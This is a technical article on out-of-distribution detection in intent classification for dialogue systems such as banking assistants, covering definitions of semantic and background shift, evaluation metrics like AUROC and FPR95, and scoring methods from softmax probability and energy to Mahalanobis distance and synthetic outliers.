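# Out-of-distribution detection in natural language understanding

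## Intents, training distributions and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of spotting inputs to a machine-learning model that come from a different source than the model's training data. In natural language understanding, which turns what people write or say into something a program can act on, the problem arises mostly in dialogue systems such as banking and voice assistants. These systems support a fixed list of requests, but most users have only a vague idea of what is on it, so some ask for things that aren't. Unless a check catches those messages first, the system will handle each one as a request it supports.

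### Intents and the closed world

Each type of request that a system supports is an *intent*, each user message is an *utterance*, and an intent classifier is a model that assigns an intent to every utterance. Developers train the classifier on example utterances labeled with their intents. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) treated a hundred examples per intent as realistic for a team with a limited budget.

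Suppose a bank's assistant has three intents: freezing an account, checking a balance and making a transfer. The classifier assigns "Freeze my account" to the first intent, and the assistant locks the account. "Can I freeze leftover soup" also contains "freeze", the word that best indicates the first intent, so the classifier may well assign it there too. The assistant would then lock the account of someone who wanted cooking advice.

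A large language model can also sort messages, often with few or no examples. Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAutoNLU*, give the usual reasons for training a small classifier instead: large models cost more to run, respond more slowly, and need either several graphics processors or calls to an outside service. They have a stake in the argument because their paper presents a software library for building small classifiers, but these constraints would matter to a bank that handles messages in bulk on its own machines.

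Training of this kind rests on the *closed-world assumption*, which Shu and colleagues (2017), in *DOC*, describe as the assumption that every class in the test data has already appeared in training. A live assistant breaks it on the first day. The trouble is that the assumption also sits in the arithmetic of the classifier's last step. For an utterance $x$ the network computes one number $o_j$ for each of its $K$ intents, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities:

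$$p(y=j\mid x)=\frac{\exp(o_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(o_i)}$$

The probabilities of the known intents add up to one, which leaves none for "none of these". If the soup question produces the outputs 2, 0 and −1 for freezing, balance and transfer, softmax gives roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. Subtracting ten from all three outputs, as if the question matched every intent far worse, leaves these probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs. An utterance that fits every intent badly, but freezing slightly less badly, can therefore be classified as a freeze request with high confidence.

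One response is to change the last step. Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), dropped the rule that the probabilities of the known classes must sum to one, and Shu and colleagues gave each class its own yes-or-no output, so all of them can be "no". A developer can also keep the softmax and reject every utterance whose top probability is low, a crude rule that is hard to beat on many benchmarks. *Unseen Class Discovery in Open-world Classification* (2018) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it denies that softmax has any capacity for rejection. But the rejection in this case comes from a check that the developer has added, and most research on detection concerns how to build that check.

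### A question about p(x, y)

The training examples are drawn from a joint distribution $p(x,y)$ of utterances and intents. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) defines detection as deciding whether a new input $x'$ is a sample from $p(x,y)$. The input is in-distribution (ID) if it is, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source.

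This definition depends on where a message came from, which the text alone may not reveal. "What's my balance" could come from a bank customer or from a phrasebook for language learners. The definition is sometimes stated for whole datasets instead. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), test data is OOD when its joint distribution over inputs and labels differs from that of the training data. That version is easier to verify, because two large sets of messages can differ clearly even when nobody could tell which set a given message came from. A detector has the harder task of judging one message at a time. An unusual message isn't necessarily OOD either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an outlier may simply come from a sparse region of the training distribution, as when a bank customer asks about their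 balance in a strange way.

"Distribution" here means the distribution of the task's own data, not of the text used for pretraining. Nearly all current classifiers start from a pretrained model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has learned general patterns of language from very large collections of text. Those collections probably contain plenty about soup, but that does not make the soup question ID for the bank. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) follows the same convention for large language models, using the labelled training set to define what is in-distribution. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) also measures unfamiliarity against the task's ID data, even when it uses pretrained models without further training.

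### Neighbouring problems

An utterance is *out-of-scope* when it matches none of the requests that the system supports, whatever its wording. The soup question is both out-of-scope and, for a classifier that has seen only banking requests, OOD. An utterance can also have just one of these properties. "Kindly suspend all activity on the account referenced in my letter of 4 March" asks for a freeze, so it is in scope, but it may well be OOD for a classifier trained only on short chat messages. Larson and colleagues trained some of their classifiers with an extra class of assorted unsupported questions. If such a class contains kitchen questions, the soup question is still out-of-scope but no longer OOD.

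Ordinary misclassification is a different fault from failed detection. "How much would I have left after sending Mum £50" is a familiar kind of balance question, but a classifier might label it a transfer. A detector should accept this message, and the remedy for the wrong label is a better classifier. Even the best classifier in the tests by Larson and colleagues mislabelled about 4% of supported requests.

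An ID message can also have more than one defensible label. "Move everything to savings and lock it" asks for both a transfer and a freeze, so a classifier may reasonably split its probability between them. Li and colleagues call this *label uncertainty*, doubt about which known label is right, and distinguish it from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the known distribution. A detector that flags low confidence mistakes ambiguous ID messages for OOD ones, and it misses the soup question if the classifier is confident about it.

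Finally, someone may deliberately alter an input to produce a wrong answer. A fraudster could pad "send £900 to this account" with extra phrases until the classifier labels it a balance check and the assistant skips a security step. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) lists inserting phrases, paraphrasing and deleting words among the standard ways to build such *adversarial examples* for text, but sets these examples aside as remote from most real-world performance problems. Arora and colleagues, by contrast, list adversarial inputs among the things that people count as OOD in practice. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), Bendale and Boult's method dealt well with unrelated images but failed on adversarial images that looked just like training samples. A detector that catches unrelated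 questions may therefore miss adversarial ones, which is a good reason to test for them separately.

### What has shifted, and how far

Data can differ from the training set in more than one respect, and detectors respond differently depending on which. Arora and colleagues split the representation of an input, $\phi(x)$, into semantic features $\phi_s(x)$, which help determine the label, and background features $\phi_b(x)$, which do not:

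$$\phi(x)=[\phi_s(x);\phi_b(x)],\qquad p(\phi_b(x)\mid y)=p(\phi_b(x))$$

The second equation means that the background features are independent of the label. *Semantic shift* is a change in the first set of features, typically because a new class has appeared. Their example is a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. *Background shift* is a change in the second set, such as topic, style or length. Film and book reviews, for instance, share many of the same words of praise, such as "best" and "beautifully", but "movie" in one becomes "book" in the other. For the bank, a question about mortgages would be a semantic shift, and the formal letter about suspending an account would be a background shift.

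The split is an idealisation, because real text does not separate cleanly into meaning and style. Arora and colleagues also assume that the two sets of features are independent, but they accept that both shifts often happen together and classify each case by the more prominent one. In the literature on images, the nearest equivalent of background shift is *covariate shift*, where $p(x)$ changes while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines semantic shift as the case where the test labels and training labels do not overlap.

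Researchers disagree about whether a detector *should* flag a background shift. The letter has a correct answer among the known intents, which the customer presumably wants. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that a model must generalise to OOD inputs wherever it can, and must detect those that belong to no known class. Generalising is often feasible. They trained a BERT model on transcribed telephone calls to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and its accuracy was 81.4% on telephone text and 82.3% on letters. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) accordingly builds semantic shift into its definition of the task. The test data has the $K$ known classes plus one extra class for everything new, and the system must sort the known classes correctly as well as pick out the extra one. Flagging the letter is a mistake on that definition but a success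 on the definition by origin, so a reader needs to know which one a study adopted to interpret its score.

"Near" and "far" OOD describe how closely the unfamiliar input resembles the training data. Liu and colleagues give a near example from banking, in which a classifier trained on transfer intents ("I would like to make a transfer") receives "What is in my bank accounts?", which belongs to the same domain but a different class. In their far example, a classifier of film-review sentiment receives a question about the first American in space. Near OOD is usually harder to detect, and it is probably more common for a bank, since most people who use a bank's chat are asking about banking.

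Terms such as "near" and "far" have no fixed meaning, even in two studies that drew on the same collection of news articles. *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (2023), which used politics and entertainment stories for training, called business stories from the same collection a "same-domain" shift and reserved "near" for articles from a different news source. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023), Baran and colleagues applied "near" to both withheld news categories and tweets on similar topics, and called an added group of non-English texts "distinct". Arshinov and colleagues use four grades. Close OOD consists of withheld intents from the same broad category as the known ones, and mid OOD of withheld intents from other categories. Far OOD comes from another dataset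 with a different domain, and very far OOD is computer-generated gibberish. A good score on "near OOD" in one paper may therefore come from a test that would be called mid or far in another.

### From a score to a flag

Most detectors that learn from ID data alone work in two steps, which Lang and colleagues write as $f(x)=d(g(x))$. The function $g$ extracts information from the classifier, such as its output probabilities or an *embedding*, the vector that represents the text at one of the model's layers. The function $d$ turns this information into a single detection score, $s(x)$. Authors differ on the sign; here a higher score means a more familiar input. The system accepts the utterance if $s(x)\ge\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a threshold, and flags it otherwise.

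A developer can set the threshold without any OOD examples. The developer takes, say, 1,000 ID utterances held out of training, computes their scores and sorts them. Placing $\gamma$ between the fiftieth and fifty-first lowest scores makes the system accept 95% of the utterances. As long as customers keep writing as they did in the sample, the system will flag about one ID message in twenty. Because the procedure uses no OOD messages, it cannot measure how many of them the system will accept.

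Developers who have examples of unfamiliar input can use them to tune a detection threshold, but the choice of examples matters. Larson and colleagues used validation data that included 100 out-of-scope questions. Arshinov and colleagues used synthetic gibberish, sequences of random letters arranged to look like words. Gibberish is easy to produce and needs no annotators, but a threshold that separates bank queries from random letters could easily be too low to reject a sensible question about an unrelated topic, such as soup.

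### Three measures, and a trap

The most common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not require a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD input. If three ID messages score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two OOD messages score 0.7 and 0.3, the ID message scores higher in five of the six possible ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. A perfect detector gets 100% and random guessing gets 50%. When Li and colleagues compared ambiguous ID photographs, which have more than one valid label, against OOD photographs, detectors that rely on the classifier's uncertainty did poorly, with an AUROC of only about 60%.

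FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a high FPR95. In one image test in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), the baseline detector had an AUROC of 95.3% but an FPR95 of 34.7%.

Out-of-scope recall is the share of out-of-scope utterances that the system flags. Larson and colleagues prefer it because a missed out-of-scope question gets a completely wrong response, while a false alarm only leads the assistant to ask the user to try again or to explain what it can do. A system that flags everything scores 100%, so recall should be reported with accuracy on supported requests. If the unfamiliar inputs are all out-of-scope and the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, recall equals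 100% minus FPR95.

Some papers report a metric that is easily confused with FPR95 but swaps the roles of ID and OOD inputs. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich treat OOD inputs as the positive class. They set the threshold so that the detector catches a fixed share of OOD inputs, then count the ID inputs that raise false alarms. Arora and colleagues do the same at 95%, under the name FAR95, as do Hendrycks and colleagues in their study of pretrained models. Liu and colleagues treat OOD as the negative class, so their "FAR@95" is the ordinary FPR95, even though its name resembles FAR95.

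The two versions can differ a good deal for the same detector. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores with mean −4 and standard deviation 2. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is −1.64, and it also accepts 12% of OOD inputs. The threshold that flags 95% of OOD inputs is −0.71, and it also flags 24% of ID inputs.

### Why the share of unfamiliar messages matters

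Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD inputs are. The experience of running a system depends on it heavily. Suppose the bank's assistant receives 10,000 messages, of which 500 are OOD, and its detector has an FPR95 of 25% at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID messages. The detector catches 375 of the 500 and misses 125. It also flags 5% of the 9,500 ID messages, which is 475 false alarms. Of its 850 flags, 375 are right, or 44%. With the same detector and threshold, the picture changes with the mix of messages:

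| OOD messages in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 25 | 495 | 13% |
| 500 | 375 | 125 | 475 | 44% |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 400 | 79% |

Misreading a reversed metric would be a serious mistake here. If the 25% were the false-alarm rate on ID messages when 95% of OOD messages are caught, the detector would find 475 of the 500 OOD messages but raise 2,375 false alarms, so only one flag in six would be correct.

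The assistant can also give wrong answers by misclassifying ID messages that the detector accepts. In the middle row, the detector accepts 9,025 ID messages, and a classifier with 96% accuracy would mislabel about 360 of them if its errors were spread evenly. The true number is probably lower, because messages that a classifier gets wrong tend to have low scores, so some will be among the 475 false alarms. Even so, misclassification may well produce more wrong answers than unfamiliar input does.

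The same arithmetic affects published scores that combine the two kinds of error. One such score is F1 for the OOD class, the harmonic mean of recall and the share of flags that are right. It is 0.56 in the middle row of the table and 0.22 in the top row. Arshinov and colleagues report an OOD F1 of 0.433 on Banking77, a dataset of 77 banking intents, and 0.761 on SNIPS, which has seven intents, both without OOD examples in training. They sized the OOD group in each test to match one of the larger intents, so OOD messages made up a much smaller fraction of the Banking77 test. Banking questions may also be harder to tell apart, but some of the gap would appear even if the detector worked equally well on both datasets.

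## How a detector scores an utterance

AUROC and FPR95 can be computed for any scoring formula. Most formulas use the classifier's output, the probability of the text under a language model, or the position of the utterance's embedding among the training examples. Developers can also train on examples of unfamiliar input if they have some or can invent them. A bank can't tell from messages about known intents what messages about unknown ones will look like, so every formula relies on an assumption about them and tends to fail when that assumption is wrong.

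### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any intent, known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_j\, p(y=j\mid x)$$

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using a classifier's highest class probability as a baseline score. This assumes that the highest probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. The probabilities can be badly misleading, as when a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But detection depends only on how the scores rank, and most real digits scored even higher, so the AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90%. On text, the results depended heavily on the data. The AUROC was 95% for a classifier of news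 stories tested on 12 withheld subjects, but 75% for a classifier of online discussion posts tested on five withheld groups. These were small models from before BERT.

The assumption fails when an unfamiliar message contains a strong cue for one intent, such as "freeze" in the soup question. Softmax depends only on the differences between a classifier's raw outputs, or *logits*, so MSP doesn't reflect their overall size. Suppose the logits for freezing, balance and transfer are (8, 3, 2) for "Freeze my account" and (3, −2, −3) for "Can I freeze leftover soup". Every logit is five points lower for the soup question, but both messages get a top probability of 0.991, so no threshold on MSP can separate them.

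The *energy score* keeps that difference. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, defined the energy of an input as the negative log-sum-exp of its logits, so the detection score is

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(o_j)$$

The largest logit dominates this sum. The score is 8.01 for the freeze request and 3.01 for the soup question, and a threshold of 5 would separate them. The two scores are closely related:

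$$\log s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_j o_j-s_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

For both messages, the right-hand side is about −0.009. MSP depends only on how far the largest logit is above the others, while energy also depends on how large the logits are overall.

Energy scoring therefore relies on familiar inputs producing larger logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues argue that training brings this about, because each step raises the logit of the correct label and lowers the others, which on balance raises the log-sum-exp for training inputs. Trained networks do often give familiar inputs large logits, but the softmax loss does not require it. Adding the same constant to all the logits of an input leaves the loss unchanged, so a classifier could fit its training data perfectly and still have almost any pattern of energies. Liu, Owens and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they describe energy as theoretically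 aligned with the probability density of the inputs.

In tests on small photographs, replacing the softmax score with the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% across six sets of unfamiliar images. The average AUROC rose by only one point, and it fell on two of the six sets. On intent detection, *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) compared the two scores on the same classifier. The softmax scores of known and unknown utterances clustered at high values, while the energy scores separated the two groups better.

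### Scores from a language model

A language model gives a probability to each *token* (a word or part of a word) in light of the tokens before it. A developer can tune one on the bank's messages, without any intent labels, and then measure how well it predicts a new message. *Perplexity* is the usual measure. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* uses its inverse, so that a higher score means more familiar text:

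$$s_{\text{PPL}}(x)=\exp\left\{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right\}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens. If the model gives the three words of "Freeze my account" the probabilities 0.02, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.008. The score is the cube root, 0.2, which corresponds to a perplexity of 5. Without this averaging, long messages would score as unfamiliar just because their product includes more numbers below one.

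Scoring by perplexity relies on the assumption that unfamiliar text is hard to predict. But a typing error, an unusual surname or a formal turn of phrase can also make a banking message hard to predict, which raises its perplexity. Some strange text is also easy to predict. Arora and colleagues found that repetition raises a text's probability so much that the text easily passes as familiar.

A *likelihood ratio* removes some of these irrelevant influences by comparing two models:

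$$s_{\text{LR}}(x)=\log p_{\text{tuned}}(x)-\log p_{\text{pre}}(x)$$

*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model tuned on the ID data as the first model and its pretrained original as the second, though its formula has the opposite sign. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, justifies using a ratio. If a developer knew the exact distributions of ID and OOD inputs, the best possible score would be the ratio of the two. Nobody knows the OOD distribution, so the pretrained model stands in for it. Scoring by the tuned model's likelihood alone amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are equally likely to be any string of characters, most of which are gibberish. Using the pretrained model makes the better assumption that people who ask a bank for something unsupported will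 still write ordinary language.

To see what the ratio cancels, split a message into a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, and assume that the two are independent, as *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) does:

$$s_{\text{LR}}(x)=\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(x_B)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x_B)}+\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(x_S)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x_S)}$$

If both models assign the background the same probability, the first term is zero. In "The machine in Aberystwyth ate my card", both models might give the place name a probability of one in 100,000. That would sharply raise the message's perplexity but add nothing to the log ratio. If the tuned model gives "card" a probability of one in 5 and the pretrained model one in 500, that word adds log 100, or about 4.6.

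The choice of second model determines how complete the cancellation is. The 2019 paper trained its background model on corrupted copies of the ID data, which keep the general statistics but lose much of the meaning. A pretrained language model is trained on many styles of writing, and tuning it on short chat messages makes chat style more probable along with banking content. A formal letter about freezing an account would therefore probably still lose points for its style.

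Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio with posts from 20 online discussion groups as the ID data and sentences from film reviews as the OOD data. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the ratio had an AUROC of 100%. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.8%, so the film sentences almost always scored as more familiar than the posts. Length is the likely reason, since this likelihood was not averaged over tokens and the film sentences are short. Uppaal and colleagues had already reached 100% on the same pair using distances between embeddings from a much smaller model, which makes the ratio's perfect score less impressive. An earlier study with smaller language models had also found that the ratio performed worse than another method.

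Most messages to a bank are short, and Zhang and colleagues say the ratio does not work on short questions alone because they contain too little information. They instead have the tuned model answer the question, then score the question and answer together. When they asked a model tuned to solve maths problems whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States, it calculated the percentage of states that have one and gave 30 as its final answer. An answer like that is much easier to recognise as out of place than the question is. The drawback is that the system has to generate a whole answer before it can decide whether to accept the message.

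### Distance from the training examples

A fine-tuned classifier places utterances with the same intent close together in its embedding space. Distance-based scores rely on unfamiliar utterances falling outside these clusters. Most use the embedding from the last layer, although layer ensembles use several layers. Contrastive training changes how the embeddings are arranged.

The simplest version measures the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance to the average embedding of each intent. *Mahalanobis distance* also takes into account how much the training embeddings vary in each direction. With $\mu_c$ as the mean of intent $c$ and $\Sigma$ as a covariance matrix shared by all intents, the score is the negative squared distance to the nearest mean:

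$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

where $z$ is the embedding of $x$. Suppose the embeddings have only two dimensions and the freeze intent has its mean at (0, 0). Familiar messages vary widely along the horizontal axis, with a standard deviation of 3, but barely along the vertical axis, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| New message | Position | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
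|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 3 |

B is half as far from the mean as A in Euclidean distance, so it looks more familiar. Mahalanobis distance reverses the order, because A is one standard deviation from the mean and B is three. If the horizontal axis records how wordy a message is and the vertical axis records whether it concerns money, the detector should flag B.

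The formula assumes that each intent's utterances form a single cluster and that all the clusters have the same shape. This seems to describe fine-tuned models fairly well. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) found that the score beat the alternatives by a wide margin on three intent datasets, and attributed the result to how uniformly fine-tuning arranges the known utterances.

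The advantage disappears when training examples are scarce. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) traced the problem to $\Sigma$. The embeddings had 768 dimensions, but five examples for each of 12 intents gave only 60 points for estimating the matrix. Sixty points can vary in at most 59 independent directions, so the matrix has no inverse. The usual substitute, a pseudoinverse, gives no weight to the other 709 directions, so the distance stays the same however unusual an utterance is in those directions.

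To check this explanation, they kept the classifier trained on 60 examples but estimated $\Sigma$ from about 30,000 utterances. The AUROC rose from 85.0% to 98.9%, and FPR95 fell from 75% to 5%. The embeddings had been good enough all along. Most of the gain had arrived by 400 utterances, but a developer with only 60 cannot use even that many, so Talur and colleagues turned to *shrinkage*, which blends the estimated matrix with a perfectly round one:

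$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}}=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma+\alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ was set to 0.1. Every direction now has some variance, so the matrix can be inverted and an unusual position counts in every direction. The results below are AUROCs with five training examples per intent, averaged over 20 runs. ROSTD is a set of requests to a voice assistant, and its coarse version merges the intents into three. CLINC150 is the 150-intent dataset that Larson and colleagues built. On SNIPS, five of the seven intents were known in each run.

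| Dataset | Training examples | Mahalanobis | With shrinkage | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, coarse | 15 | 71.4% | 94.9% | 93.4% | 93.0% |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6% | 90.2% | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 92.1% |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 94.1% |

Uncorrected Mahalanobis distance improves steadily with the number of examples, which is consistent with the explanation. Shrinkage fixes its poor performance with few examples, but the evidence that the corrected score is better than energy is weaker. On the first three datasets, its lead is at most 1.5 points, while scores varied between runs by about three points. MSP is never more than three points behind the best method, which is a good result for a score that requires no extra computation.

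The same study also tried keeping only the diagonal of $\Sigma$, which ignores correlations between dimensions. In principle, this can discard a lot of information. If two dimensions each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean by Euclidean distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 1 and 20. With the diagonal alone, both are 2. In practice, the diagonal version came within half a point of shrinkage on all four datasets, probably because correlations are hard to estimate from so few examples.

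A developer can avoid the covariance matrix altogether by comparing an utterance with individual training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) first rescales every embedding to length one. The score is the negative distance to the $k$-th nearest training embedding:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x)=-\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert_2$$

This score does not assume that an intent's examples form a cluster of any particular shape. It can therefore handle an intent that splits into two clusters, such as "freeze my card" and "I've lost my wallet", where the mean would fall in the empty space between them. It does assume that a given distance means the same thing everywhere, so it works poorly if some intents are much more varied than others. The choice of $k$ matters too. With $k=1$, a single mislabelled training message about soup would make every soup question look familiar.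 With $k=10$ and only five examples per intent, the tenth neighbour of an ordinary request has to come from a different intent.

*Cosine similarity* to the nearest training example is a common alternative:

$$s_{\cos}(x)=\max_i\,\frac{z^{\top}z_i}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert}$$

For embeddings of length one, the squared distance between two points equals two minus twice their cosine similarity. Cosine similarity to the nearest example therefore ranks utterances in the same order as the nearest-neighbour score with $k=1$. Neither score depends on the embedding's original length, much as MSP does not depend on the overall size of the logits, so both lose useful information if unfamiliar inputs tend to have short embeddings.

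Adding intents makes OOD utterances harder to detect with any distance score, because it leaves less empty space. When Talur and colleagues increased the number of known intents from 3 to 20, the distance from an OOD utterance to the nearest intent mean fell by 20%.

### Training on outliers

All of these scores take what a model trained on familiar data happens to produce. Training on examples of unfamiliar input, or *outliers*, can make the difference larger. The best-known method is *outlier exposure*, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes it, training pushes the classifier's probabilities for outliers towards uniform, so that with three intents each would get a third. One way to do this is to add a second term to the ordinary loss:

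$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(y\mid x_{\text{in}})-\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log p(y=j\mid x_{\text{out}})$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. MSP then works better because training has made its assumption truer.

Liu, Owens and colleagues applied the idea to energy by penalizing ID inputs whose energy is too high and outliers whose energy is too low. In their image tests, FPR95 averaged 3.3% after this training and 8.5% after outlier exposure, compared with 33.0% for energy on a classifier that had neither kind of training. The training outliers came from a huge collection of web images, a different source from the test images. A bank would have more trouble finding an equivalent collection, because the unfamiliar messages it is most likely to receive are also about banking.

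#### Mixing outliers from known intents

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, made outliers out of the known data. They took the embeddings of two utterances with different intents and mixed them in random proportions:

$$z_{\text{mix}}=\theta z_1+(1-\theta)z_2$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two embeddings, and $\theta$ is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

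One method trains a classifier with an extra class for everything unknown. Some of the training examples for that class are mixtures of requests with different intents, such as a freeze request and a transfer request. Such a mixture lies between the two intents, where a hard OOD message might plausibly fall. Sentences from public collections of reviews and reading-comprehension texts serve as easier outliers. The classifier needs no threshold because the extra class competes directly with the known intents.

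The mixtures improved accuracy more than the public sentences did. With a quarter of CLINC150's intents known and the rest withheld, overall accuracy was 82.0% with mixtures alone, 37.6% with public sentences alone and 88.4% with both. Without either kind of outlier it was 19.8%, but that model had no way to reject anything, so its score doesn't indicate how well a thresholded classifier would do.

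Every mixture lies on a line between two known utterances, so it can never represent a message that is far from all of them, which may be why the public sentences still helped. Some mixtures also overlap with legitimate requests. For example, "my card's been stolen" belongs roughly halfway between "freeze my card" and "send me a new card". When Zhan and colleagues raised the number of mixtures in each training batch to 5,000, accuracy on a banking dataset dropped markedly, and they suspect this kind of overlap was the cause.

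#### Asking a language model to write them

Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, used a large model, Llama 3 70B, to write the outliers. For near OOD, the prompt included ID examples and asked for something related but different. For far OOD, the model first wrote a few seed examples, then used them as patterns for more. After filtering out poor or repetitive text, they fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, to sort texts into two known classes and an OOD class. They also trained a version on real OOD examples as an ideal for comparison, and computed MSP and energy from a two-class model trained without outliers.

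One set of known data was news-site comments, sorted into toxic and harmless, and the other was exchanges between users and a language model about unethical but non-violent behaviour. Neither set consisted of intents. The table gives the FPR95 of each method.

| Known data | Unfamiliar data | MSP | Energy | Written outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | Maths problems | 100.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
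| Comments | Programming problems | 100.0% | 80.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Comments | Film reviews | 92.3% | 70.4% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Comments | Statements about minorities | 92.8% | 84.9% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Exchanges | Maths problems | 91.4% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Exchanges | Programming problems | 98.6% | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Exchanges | Sex, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 92.5% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Exchanges | Discrimination and hate speech | 93.4% | 92.9% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

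The written outliers beat MSP and energy in every test, often by a very large margin. Part of that margin arises because the task suits MSP badly, since a toxicity classifier can be very confident, and correctly so, that a maths problem is harmless. In one case, where the outliers concerned sex, drugs and weapons, adding the extra class reduced accuracy on the known exchanges from 83.5% to 68.9%. Using a separate detector alongside the original classifier avoids this loss, and in the tests on comments it worked about as well as the three-class model.

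The bigger reservation is that the researchers' prompts to Llama 3 name the topic of each test set. For the maths test, they asked for maths problems and even specified the marker that the real dataset puts before its final answers. For the film-review test, they asked for film reviews. The study therefore shows that invented examples can replace real ones when a developer already knows what the unfamiliar input will be about. A bank might anticipate some topics, such as mortgages, but it won't anticipate unrelated ones, such as soup.

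In one experiment, a model trained on written statements about minorities and written maths problems had an FPR95 of zero on programming problems, a topic it had never seen. This is encouraging, but maths and programming problems resemble each other far more than either resembles a news comment. Zhan and colleagues also found some evidence with intents, where switching the source of their public sentences from reviews and reading texts to banking or programming questions changed accuracy by about one point. However, they kept the mixed embeddings throughout, and these accounted for most of the method's performance.

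A classifier with an extra class may have trouble when real inputs differ from the invented outliers, because it learns a boundary between the known intents and the outliers it has seen. Its probabilities still have to add up to one, now over $K+1$ classes, so it has to assign even a message that resembles neither group to one of them. If the outliers were all about mortgages and insurance, the word "freeze" could still send the soup question to the freeze intent. A developer can measure this risk by leaving one topic at a time out of the invented outliers and checking how many messages on that topic the system accepts. A threshold on energy or distance may also help as a second check, since those scores do not depend on anyone having guessed the topic.

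### What each score requires

All the methods need ID examples. They differ in what else a developer has to supply and in how much computation it takes to score each new message.

| Score | Intent labels | Outliers | What the system must store | Access to the model | Extra work per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | To train the classifier | None | Nothing extra | Probabilities | Almost none |
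| Energy | To train the classifier | None | Nothing extra | Logits | Almost none |
| Perplexity | None | None | A tuned language model | Token probabilities | One pass through the language model |
| Likelihood ratio | None | None | Tuned and pretrained models | Token probabilities | Two passes, plus an answer if the message is short |
| Mahalanobis | For the intent means | None | One mean per intent and a matrix | Embeddings | One matrix multiplication per intent |
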